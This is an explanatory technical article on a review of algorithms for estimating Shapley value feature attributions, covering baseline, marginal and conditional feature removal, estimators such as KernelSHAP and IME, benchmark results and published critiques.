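# Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee's review of algorithms for Shapley value feature attributions

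## What is a Shapley value attribution, and what did the review set out to sort?

A Shapley value attribution divides a single prediction of a machine learning model among its input features, giving each feature a number for its share. The rule for dividing comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share credit among the members of a group. Applying the rule to a model is difficult because someone has to decide what the model should do when a feature is missing, and because the exact calculation takes far too long for most models. Researchers have written many algorithms that handle these two problems differently, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) reviews 24 of them.

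Hugh Chen and Ian Covert, as equal first authors, wrote the review with Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. It came out as a preprint in July 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2023. Chen also included it as a chapter in his 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*.

Chen and colleagues wanted to clear up confusion that starts with the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, and the software package "shap" became the best-known tool of its kind. Their paper defined the attributions by averaging the model's output over values of the missing features that fit the known ones. Such averages are hard to compute, so the paper also suggested a substitute that ignores the dependence between known and missing features. Some later algorithms followed the definition and others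 the substitute. Two analysts can therefore correctly calculate "SHAP values" for the same model and input and get different numbers. Chen and colleagues think the literature has become so hard to navigate that people may misuse the methods.

### Splitting one prediction

A *local feature attribution* is a list of numbers, one per feature, that explains a model's output for one input, called the *explicand*. For example, if a linear model is f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the explicand is (1, 1), the prediction is 5. It seems natural to multiply each coefficient by its feature's value, which credits x₁ with 2 and x₂ with 3. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the 2 is what x₁ = 1 adds compared with x₁ = 0, so this method assumes that zero is a sensible alternative, which it may not be.

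Adding an interaction gives f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂. The prediction at (1, 1) rises to 9, and because the extra 4 appears only when both features are 1, it isn't obvious how much of it to credit to each feature.

Game theory has a vocabulary for this. The features are the players, and a *coalition* S is a subset of them that counts as present while the rest count as absent. The *value function* v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. (The review's term for v is the coalitional game.) A model does not come with such a function. Most models need every input in order to run at all, so somebody must supply stand-in values for the absent features. In this example the stand-ins come from a *baseline*, a fixed reference input, here (0, 0):

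| Features present | Input to the model | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 2 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | 3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (1, 1) | 9 |

A feature's *marginal contribution* is the change in v when it joins a coalition, and it depends on which features are already there. For example, x₁ adds 2 to the empty coalition but 6 once x₂ is present. If each feature gets credit for what it adds on its own, the credits are 2 and 3, which leaves 4 of the 9 unassigned. If each instead gets credit for the drop in v when it leaves the full set, the credits are 6 and 7, which add up to 13 because the interaction is counted twice.

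The Shapley value is a weighted average of the marginal contributions to every coalition that the feature could join:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here D is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. If we add the features one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features there are two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 7. If x₂ comes first, it adds 3 and x₁ then adds 6. The averages are 4 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, which sum to 9. Each average is the feature's own term plus half of the interaction.

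### What the axioms guarantee

The formula is appealing because it is the only rule that satisfies four fairness conditions listed by Chen and colleagues. *Efficiency* means that the attributions sum to v for all features minus v for none, which is 9 − 0 in the example. *Symmetry* means that two features that always contribute equally get equal credit. *Missingness* means that a feature that never contributes anything gets no credit. *Monotonicity* means that if a feature always contributes more in one game than in another, it gets more credit in that game.

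Other lists of properties single out the same formula. *Shapley values*, a lecture by Covert and Lee (2022) for a university course on explainable AI, uses linearity in place of Chen's monotonicity. Linearity means that the credits for a sum of games are the sums of the credits for each game, so we can check the example term by term. The attributions are (2, 0) for 2x₁, (0, 3) for 3x₂, and, by symmetry, (2, 2) for 4x₁x₂, which add up to (4, 5).

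These guarantees all hold for v, but they do not automatically carry over to the model f. For example, a model might use body mass index and ignore weight. If the values substituted for an absent body mass index must be plausible for the person's weight, adding weight to a coalition changes those values and therefore changes v. Weight then receives some credit even though f never uses it. This violates no axiom, since weight does contribute in the game v. Many people would still expect weight to receive zero credit, and Sundararajan and Najmi have turned that expectation into an axiom about the model. Chen and colleagues warn against conflating the two kinds of axiom. Users who choose Shapley values for their fairness properties need to know how v was built before they can tell what those properties mean for their model.

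### Why the exact calculation gets out of hand

Each new feature doubles the work, because every existing coalition can now appear with or without it. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions, and twenty make more than a million. Covert and Lee treat brute force as infeasible beyond about 20 features. One of the models on which Chen and colleagues test their algorithms has 79 features, or roughly 6 × 10²³ coalitions, and another has 280.

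The number of coalitions also often understates the computation required. With a single baseline, each v(S) takes one run of the model, but if the stand-ins come from 100 rows of data, it takes 100 runs and an average. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast exact method that works for every game. An algorithm has to approximate the values or use some special structure in the model.

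### Two factors, 24 algorithms

Chen and colleagues sort the algorithms by how they remove features and how they make the calculation tractable. The removal approach determines v, and therefore the exact Shapley values. The estimation strategy determines how close an algorithm gets to those values and how much computation it needs.

The running example shows why the two need separate treatment. If the baseline changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the output with no features present becomes f(1, 0) = 2. Adding x₁ then changes nothing, and adding x₂ raises the output to 9, so the attributions change from 4 and 5 to 0 and 7. Both pairs are exact, and more computation would not make them agree, because the first divides up a rise from 0 to 9 and the second a rise from 2 to 9.

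Unlike a difference in removal approach, estimation error shrinks with more samples. With the baseline (0, 0), an algorithm that saves time by drawing a single random order of the features returns either (2, 7) or (6, 3). Both are wrong, but repeated draws average out at the correct values, (4, 5). So when two sets of "SHAP values" disagree, the first thing to compare is the removal approach, because more samples can help only if both analysts were estimating the same quantity.

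The main ways of removing a feature differ in how they choose replacement values. *Baseline* Shapley values use values from one reference input, *marginal* Shapley values use values drawn from the data without regard to the present features, and *conditional* Shapley values use values that fit the present features. Estimation methods divide mainly into *model-agnostic* methods, which need only the model's outputs, and *model-specific* methods, which use the structure of a linear model, a tree model or a neural network.

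The review's central table has 15 rows for model-agnostic algorithms and 9 for model-specific ones, excluding minor variants. For each algorithm, the table lists the estimation strategy, the removal approach and how the removal is carried out. It also records whether the method is free of bias (systematic error) and variance (random scatter from run to run). The same name can refer to methods that estimate different quantities. KernelSHAP, a method based on weighted regression, has one row for marginal values and two, in adapted forms, for conditional values. TreeSHAP, for decision trees and their ensembles, has one row for each, so an analyst who reports only that the values came from TreeSHAP leaves it unclear whether they are marginal or conditional.

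Two rows show how to read the table:

| Method | Estimation strategy | Removal approach | Bias-free | Variance-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IME | random orders | marginal | yes | no |
| Shapley cohort refinement | random orders | conditional | no | no |

IME, the Interactions-based Method for Explanation, comes from a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. It handles one feature at a time, averaging that feature's marginal contributions over random feature orderings and using values from rows of data to fill in absent features. The estimate varies between runs because the orderings and rows are drawn at random, but it is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the true marginal Shapley value.

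Cohort refinement also uses random orders, so its estimates have the same kind of scatter. The removal step introduces another error. To estimate v for a coalition, the method averages the model's predictions over data rows that resemble the explicand on the features that are present. Exact matches are usually too scarce, so it has to accept near matches, such as rows within an inch in height. The average over near matches differs from the average over exact matches, and drawing more orders doesn't correct the difference.

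None of the nine rows for methods that target conditional values has a "yes" for being free of bias. No model-agnostic row has a "yes" for being free of variance, though according to a note, L-Shapley and C-Shapley can run without randomness if the user allows enough model evaluations. Only three methods, all model-specific, have a "yes" in both columns: LinearSHAP, the marginal version of TreeSHAP, and Shallow ShapNet, a neural network with a restricted design. The bias column measures each method against its own target, so IME's "yes" is not evidence that it comes close to the conditional values, which differ from the values it targets.

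### The review in Covert's work

The idea of sorting methods by how they remove features comes from *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), which described 26 explanation methods in a single framework. Covert, Lundberg and Lee argued that each method involves three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the effects. The behaviour can be a prediction, or the model's error on one example or a whole dataset. The Shapley value is the most popular of many ways to summarise the effects. Occlusion, for instance, sets features to zero and records how much the prediction changes, which gives the 6 and 7 that summed to 13 in the running example.

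The review narrows this framework by concentrating on predictions for single inputs and on the Shapley value as the summary, so of the three original choices, only how to remove features remains open. Estimation becomes the second factor because the Shapley value requires so many coalitions. Covert and colleagues had argued that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability, whereas the review recommends both marginal and conditional values, for different purposes.

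The 2021 paper and the review also classify the 2010 version of IME differently. The 2021 paper describes it as drawing replacement values uniformly from each feature's range, while the review's table lists it as marginal. If the 2021 description is right, IME is still correct on average, but for a third quantity, so the table's "yes" for bias does not apply to marginal Shapley values. The estimation strategy is the same either way.

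Seven of the 24 rows come from papers that at least one of the review's authors co-wrote: KernelSHAP, FastSHAP, DeepSHAP, two methods for linear models and the two versions of TreeSHAP. Chen developed the exact marginal algorithm for trees, and dblp's *Ian Covert*, a bibliography of his publications, includes FastSHAP and a 2021 paper on improving KernelSHAP.

This matters little for most of the table, since a reader can work out from a method's design whether it has bias or variance. Two entries are less certain. The table lists KernelSHAP as unbiased partly because experiments by Covert and Lee found no bias at moderate sample sizes. It lists SGD-Shapley, a rival that solves the same regression problem in another way, as biased because it showed high bias in the review's own experiments. Both verdicts may well be right, and the code is public, but they rely on tests that the authors ran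 on their own method and a competitor's.

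## What should replace a feature that is "removed"?

Baseline, marginal and conditional Shapley values use different value functions because they fill in absent features differently. In the formulas below, xᵉ is the explicand, and the subscripts S and S̄ denote the present and absent features.

Baseline Shapley values take every replacement from one reference input xᵇ:

$$v(S)=f(x^e_S,\;x^b_{\bar S})$$

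Marginal Shapley values average the model's output over replacements drawn from the data, whatever the present features are. In practice an analyst picks a *background set* E, a collection of data rows, and averages over it:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x_{\bar S})}\bigl[f(x^e_S,x_{\bar S})\bigr]\approx\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x^b\in E}f(x^e_S,\;x^b_{\bar S})$$

Conditional Shapley values also average, but only over replacements that fit the present features:

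$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x_{\bar S}\mid x^e_S)}\bigl[f(x^e_S,x_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The marginal formula averages baseline games, one for each row of E, so by linearity marginal Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values. The earlier model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ gave attributions of (4, 5) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 7) with the baseline (1, 0). If those two rows are the background set, the marginal values are (2, 6). They sum to 8, which is the prediction of 9 minus the average output of 1 for the two rows.

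### The trouble with a single baseline

A single baseline is quick to compute and exact, but it can make an attribution depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, applied to a man. If the data code men as 0, an all-zeros baseline gives gender an attribution of 0, because his gender already matches the baseline. If the data code men as 1, and the model is adjusted to keep every prediction the same, the attribution becomes −10. The man and his prediction are the same in both cases, but the baseline now represents a woman instead of a man.

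With the mean as the baseline, a linear model's attributions don't depend on how gender is coded. If half the people in the data are men, gender gets −5 under either coding. But the mean gender is then halfway between male and female, a value that no row contains, and a nonlinear model may give strange outputs for it. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit, so a mean baseline makes average-looking regions seem unimportant. Many analysts therefore prefer to average over a distribution of baselines.

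### Two correlated features

Suppose the model is f = x₁, and the data also contain a second feature, x₂, which the model never uses. Both features are standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9, and the explicand is (1, 1).

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. Marginal sampling replaces x₁ regardless of x₂, so the average output is 0. Under conditional sampling, x₁ averages about 0.9 when x₂ = 1. The marginal Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional value of x₁ is the average of 1 (when it comes first) and 0.1 (when it comes second), which is 0.55, and x₂ gets the other 0.45. In general, for a correlation of ρ, x₁ gets 1 − ρ/2 and x₂ gets ρ/2, so two perfect copies would share the credit equally even though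 the model uses only one of them.

The same thing happens with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used records of 25,535 people from NHANES, an American health survey, to predict death within five years. Their linear model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Marginal values gave body mass index no credit. Conditional values gave it substantial credit and reduced the shares of the other features. (The review retells this example with arm circumference in place of waist.)

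### True to the model or true to the data

Whether that credit is a mistake depends on what the attribution is for. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call such credit counterintuitive. They also argue that the well-known uniqueness theorem means little when so many versions of the Shapley value satisfy it, and they support the baseline version with its own uniqueness result.

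Marginal values work well for changing a model's output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, and set up to ten of them to the mean in each order. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster than the conditional one. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature is set to its mean. The test does show how conditional values can mislead an applicant, since they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and changing that feature has no effect on the prediction.

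However, marginal values depend on the model's output for inputs that may never occur. In the two-feature example, marginal sampling may pair x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, which is more than four standard deviations from the value expected when x₁ = 1. This does no harm when f = x₁, but a flexible model's output at such a point can be almost arbitrary. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of an engineered feature x₃ = x₁x₂. Replacing x₃ while keeping the other two nearly always breaks the equation, so the explanation depends on model behaviour that the training data never constrained. Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses, so that the attributions make the models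 look fair. Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), conclude from their experiments that analysts should avoid unrealistic inputs by using conditional values.

Conditional values can also reveal a proxy. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model but keeps features that predict it, the characteristic still receives credit under conditional values. Conditional values are also useful when the model is only a means of studying the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the true 40 than ranking by marginal values. However, marginal values also improved when the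 researchers switched to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so a better choice of model could provide some of the same benefit.

The review recommends both marginal and conditional values because marginal values describe a model's functional form and conditional values describe which features carry information about its output. The 2020 paper that Lundberg and Lee wrote with Chen and Janizek calls being true to the model the best choice for most applications. The software follows this preference in practice, since KernelSHAP uses marginal sampling. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises the preference for separating a model from the setting where people use it, which makes the model's effect on real populations harder to judge. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley variants with human analysts, found that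 the conditional variant, which uses realistic replacement values, made the analysts significantly more confident without making them more accurate.

Causal knowledge offers another way to divide the credit. *Asymmetric* Shapley values average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the two-feature example, if x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ always comes first and gets all the credit. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ gets 0.9 and x₁ gets 0.1. The result depends heavily on which feature causes the other, and the data in this example cannot settle that, because two Gaussian variables can have the same joint distribution either way. Chen and colleagues regard the need for a causal graph as the major drawback of such methods, since analysts rarely have one. Some later work tries to learn the graph from data. In a talk on causal Shapley values, Bucur (2025) cites Wang, Zhang and Fu, who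 did this with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. Users of that algorithm don't need a known graph, but they would have to defend its assumption that relationships are linear with non-Gaussian noise.

### Estimating conditional values

Marginal values are easy to estimate because any set of rows can supply the replacements. Conditional values require knowing the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, for every coalition. Cohort refinement, which averages the predictions for similar rows, works worst for large coalitions because few rows are close to the explicand on many features.

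If the features are jointly Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, there is a formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\bar S}\mid x_S]=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

This approach produced the 0.9 in the table. It is fast but can be badly wrong when the data are not Gaussian. A *generative model* requires weaker assumptions. It is a neural network trained to fill in absent features given any set of present ones. The analyst then runs f on many of the completed inputs and averages the outputs.

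Other methods estimate the average output directly. A conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error, so if we hide some features and train a second model to predict f's output from the rest, its predictions should approach v(S). A *surrogate model* does this for all coalitions at once by hiding different features in different training examples. Developers can also train the original model to handle missing features, or train a separate model for each coalition.

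Chen and colleagues favour generative and surrogate models, partly because they see problems with the alternatives. They object that matching gives poor estimates and that Gaussian methods assume too much. Training with missing features doesn't help with a model that already exists, and separately trained models may have little to do with the model being explained. Between generative and surrogate models, they lean towards surrogates, which need only one evaluation per coalition rather than many and were more accurate in Frye and colleagues' experiments. But nobody knows the true conditional expectations outside simple synthetic data, so it is hard to say how wrong any of these methods is. Chen and colleagues therefore call for systematic evaluations.

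### What the comparisons found

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) took up that request in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight Gaussian features with correlations between neighbours of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, trained on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true Shapley values and measure each method's error. As expected, methods that assumed Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data were generally the most accurate when the features were correlated. On a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, the Gaussian method did worse, and a generative model called VAEAC was usually second only to the method that assumed the right distribution. When correlations were strong, methods that ignored them were often the least accurate.

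Real data required a different measure, the squared difference between the full prediction f(x) and the estimate of v(S), averaged over coalitions and test rows. Lower is better, but even a perfect method doesn't score zero. In the two-feature example, knowing x₂ leaves x₁ with a variance of 0.19, and knowing x₁ leaves nothing uncertain, so a perfect method scores their average, 0.095. With real data this minimum is unknown, so the scores can rank methods but can't show how close the best one is to the truth. The measure also evaluates estimates of v(S) rather than the Shapley values, although the two gave similar rankings in the simulations.

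Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, later reran the comparison with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN makes predictions for a new table without any further training, which makes it cheap to use a fresh one for each coalition. These are the scores from both studies on three of the datasets:

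| Method | Abalone (7 features) | Wine (11) | Adult (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring correlations | 8.679 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.118 | not run |
| Generative (VAEAC) | 1.182 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Surrogate network, Frye's design | 1.244 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Surrogate network, Olsen's design | 1.169 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Best separate models before TabPFN | 1.169 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Best separate TabPFN | 1.135 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

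Separate models, which the review had set aside, do best in every column. Olsen and colleagues trained theirs on f's predictions, which removes the concern that the models would have little to do with f. They work best when they resemble f. On the Wine dataset, for example, f was a random forest and random forests did best. However, Chen and colleagues were right to worry about the amount of computation. The Adult dataset needs 16,382 models, and the best method took 35 days of processor time.

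On the Adult dataset, both surrogate networks scored worse than a method that ignores correlations between features, and Frye's design also did so on Wine. A surrogate random forest reached 0.085 on Wine, so the surrogate approach itself may be sound. Of the two approaches the review favours, the generative model has held up better.

TabPFN's main advantage is speed. On a version of Abalone with eight features, it beat VAEAC by about 3% and took 4 minutes compared with nearly 12 hours, though TabPFN ran on a graphics card and VAEAC on an ordinary processor. Olsen and Christensen say that when TabPFN is not the best method, it is only marginally worse. That is fair for Adult, but on Wine TabPFN's best score was 0.129, against 0.071 for the best method, and its default version scored 0.145, the same score as from ignoring the correlations.

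None of these datasets has more than 14 features, and nobody could apply the winning approach to every coalition of the review's 79-feature model. For larger problems, Olsen and colleagues suggest VAEAC or surrogates, but they expect accuracy to fall there too. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistical theory for conditional values with continuous features. It uses copulas, which describe the dependence between features separately from each feature's own distribution.

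### Is the Shapley value the right measure at all?

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are often a poor measure of feature importance, a problem that better estimates would not fix. They call the choice between marginal and conditional values a catch-22, because marginal values rely on unrealistic inputs and conditional values require extra modelling. Conditional values also depend on which features an analyst lists. Suppose that f = AB, where A and B are independent with mean 0, and both equal 1 for the explicand. Each gets 0.5. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, then A's share rises to 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The model's predictions do not change, but A now looks four times as important as B.

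Chen and colleagues reply that correlated features are a problem for every measure of importance. Even in linear regression, quite different coefficients can fit correlated data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) makes this precise with a computer-checked proof that, when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If two equally good models rely on correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that orders every pair and stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them.

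This is a good answer to the catch-22, but Kumar and colleagues also give examples that involve no correlation. If f is a product of independent features with mean 0, every feature gets the same credit whatever its value. For x₁x₂ at (10, 0.1), each gets 0.5. That result is defensible, since replacing either feature by its mean makes the product zero. Their example about acting on an explanation is harder to answer. Let f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard Gaussian, and take a person with x = 1. The average output is 0 and this person's is 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. The output is highest at x = 1, but someone who saw the +2 might conclude that raising x further would increase it.

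Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For moderately rich classes of models, any attribution method that satisfies efficiency and linearity can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They advise users to define the task first and then query the model directly, which for the person with x = 1 means trying x = 1.1.

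Huang and Marques-Silva object on logical grounds. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature *relevant* if it appears in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction. They prove that irrelevant features can get Shapley values larger in absolute value than those of relevant features, even in functions of yes-or-no variables. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. For the explicand (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone fixes the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 1.5 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 0.5 with x₂ known, and 1 with both known. Adding x₁ first lowers the average by 0.5, and adding it second raises the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is −0.5.

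One reply is that the two measures describe different things. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already described Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets of features as equally valid standards, the first for average effects around an input and the second for the input on its own. The critics respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that people have justified Shapley values with much stronger claims, which a score of 0 for a decisive feature contradicts. That is a fair criticism of how people describe Shapley values, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

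*The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper by the same critics, provides a stronger reply. It traces these failures to the usual value function, not the Shapley value itself, and proposes a corrected version. The small example shows that changing v can be enough. If v(S) is the probability that the output stays at 1, it equals 0.5 until x₁ is known and 1 afterwards, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. However, the attributions then add up to a change in that probability instead of the difference between the prediction and the average output.

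## How do estimators that work for any model differ, and which is most accurate?

A model-agnostic estimator needs only v(S) for the coalitions it evaluates, so it works with any way of removing features. Chen and colleagues trace these estimators to four mathematically equivalent definitions of the Shapley value, each of which leads to a different way to sample.

### Four routes to 4 and 5

In the two-feature example, v is 0 with no features, 2 with x₁, 3 with x₂ and 9 with both. The definition used so far, a weighted average over coalitions, gives each feature's two marginal contributions a weight of ½. So x₁ gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4 and x₂ gets ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5. ApproSemivalue, a method by Castro and colleagues, handles each feature separately and draws coalitions with these weights as probabilities. Few people use it because drawing from that distribution is awkward.

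Random orders make it easy to draw coalitions, since the features that come before feature i form a coalition with exactly the right probability. As before, the two orders give (2, 7) and (6, 3), which average to (4, 5). IME draws separate orders for each feature and uses two evaluations of v for each marginal contribution. ApproShapley adds every feature in turn along one order, so each evaluation ends one step and starts the next. It therefore needs about half as many evaluations, and its attributions always sum to the correct total. IME's attributions may not. For example, if x₁ comes first in the order drawn for x₁, and x₂ comes first in the order drawn for x₂, the estimates are 2 and 3, which sum to 5 instead of 9. Users can correct the total by splitting the shortfall equally among the features, which also brings the estimates closer to the true values. Here, each estimate rises by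 2, giving 4 and 5.

Shapley values also solve a regression problem. If we approximate v by adding up one number β per present feature, the Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}W(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad W(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

while summing to v(D) − v(∅). In the example, we minimise (β₁ − 2)² + (β₂ − 3)² subject to β₁ + β₂ = 9. The unconstrained answers, 2 and 3, fall short by 4, and splitting that equally gives 4 and 5. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to W and solves the regression for the ones it has drawn. Every evaluation then helps to estimate every feature's attribution.

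The remaining definition integrates the expected marginal contribution over q from 0 to 1, where q is the probability of including each of the other features. For x₁ the expected contribution is 2(1 − q) + 6q = 2 + 4q, which integrates to 4. For x₂ it is 3 + 4q, which integrates to 5. Multilinear extension sampling, by Okhrati and Lipani, uses evenly spaced values of q and draws two coalitions at each. The even spacing reduces the variance but adds some bias when there are few values of q. With random q, the method draws coalitions from the same distribution as IME. KernelSHAP is therefore the only one of these methods that doesn't average marginal contributions.

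### KernelSHAP's small bias

KernelSHAP uses the same sampled coalitions to estimate both how often features occur together and how v changes with those features. The weights W already determine how often features occur together, so Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built a version that uses the exact frequencies. This version is unbiased, but it is noisier than the original, in which the two sampling errors partly cancel.

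In the example, the original returns (2, 7) or (6, 3) after a single draw, depending on which coalition it drew. The unbiased version returns (6.5, 2.5) or (1.5, 7.5). Both average to (4, 5), but each value from the unbiased version is off by 2.5 instead of 2, and its variance stays 56% higher no matter how many coalitions it draws. In general, Covert and Lee found that the original has negligible extra bias and much lower variance, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

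They also developed a rule for when to stop. The algorithm estimates the standard deviation of each attribution as it runs, and stops once the largest is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. This rule controls only random error. If the values of v come from a poor model of the conditional distribution, the algorithm will converge to the wrong answer, and its estimated uncertainty will still be small.

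Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, answered two questions that Covert and Lee had left open. They showed that the original KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased, because there is always some chance that the sampled coalitions fail to determine a unique solution. They also showed that its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as Covert and Lee had conjectured. The formula they derived for the size of the error was already accurate at 256 samples in a test with four features.

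### Pairing, adaptive allocation and the benchmark

Two modifications can speed up most of these methods. *Paired sampling*, which the review calls antithetic sampling, evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. *Adaptive allocation* spends more samples on features whose marginal contributions vary most. It requires a method that handles features separately, so it works with IME but not with ApproShapley or KernelSHAP.

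Chen and colleagues tested the methods on XGBoost models, which are ensembles of decision trees, with 100 trees each. The models predicted diabetes progression from 10 features, five-year mortality in NHANES from 79, and the number of comments on a blog post from 280. For each model they chose one explicand and one baseline, and computed the exact baseline Shapley values with TreeSHAP. They then ran each method 100 times at each sample size. These are some of the variances:

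| Method | Diabetes, 500 samples | NHANES, 5,000 | Blog, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 16.3 | 0.035 | 1,032 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 13.0 | 0.0043 | 77 |
| ApproShapley | 24.8 | 0.032 | 246 |
| ApproShapley, paired | 20.6 | 0.0051 | 79 |
| Multilinear, paired | 23.4 | 0.0043 | 79 |
| IME | 53.8 | 0.063 | 534 |
| IME, adaptive | 45.6 | 0.022 | 58 |
| Multilinear by feature, adaptive | 34.5 | 0.013 | 41 |

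Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest on the diabetes and NHANES data. For the NHANES model, however, pairing mattered much more than the choice among KernelSHAP, ApproShapley and multilinear sampling. Pairing reduced KernelSHAP's variance by a factor of eight, while paired KernelSHAP converged only slightly faster than the other paired methods.

The best performer on the blog data was a feature-by-feature version of multilinear sampling with adaptive allocation, which Chen and colleagues devised for the benchmark. They attribute this to the many features, out of 280, that hardly matter or don't interact with others. The marginal contributions of such features barely vary, so an adaptive method soon stops sampling them. To test this explanation, they expanded the diabetes data with 100 dummy features that had no effect. Convergence slowed, but least for the adaptive methods. None of the variants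 they tested combined adaptive allocation with pairing, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the gains add up.

The ranking also depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples on the blog data, the adaptive methods could not produce an estimate for every feature, while paired KernelSHAP had a variance of about 14,400. With 500 samples, paired KernelSHAP's variance was over 500 million, compared with about 91,000 for plain ApproShapley, probably because 500 samples form only 250 pairs, which are too few to determine 280 attributions by regression.

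The diabetes results are less informative than they look because, with ten features and a single baseline, 1,024 runs of the model are enough to compute the exact Shapley values. The benchmark continues to 100,000 samples, where paired KernelSHAP still has some error because it repeatedly samples the same coalitions.

One type of model, one explicand and one baseline are a narrow basis for a ranking. Later tests showed that neural networks can behave differently from tree ensembles. The verdict on SGD-Shapley also looks unreliable. On the blog data its variance never fell below 10¹⁴, which suggests that its gradient steps were diverging and that a smaller step size might have helped. On the diabetes data it almost matched unpaired KernelSHAP by 100,000 samples.

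### Why pairing works

In 2023 pairing was a trick that worked for reasons nobody had fully explained. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supplied the explanation: Shapley values depend only on the differences between complementary coalitions. They split v into an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}$$

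The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. The example has two complementary pairs. The value with both features minus the value with neither is 9, and the value with x₁ alone minus the value with x₂ alone is 2 − 3 = −1. These two differences are enough to calculate the Shapley values, which are (9 − 1)/2 = 4 for x₁ and (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for x₂.

If we add 100 to the output whenever exactly one feature is present, the differences and the Shapley values don't change. But a single random order now gives (102, −93) or (−94, 103), so an unpaired method has very high variance. A paired method averages both orders and gets (4, 5) from the first pair.

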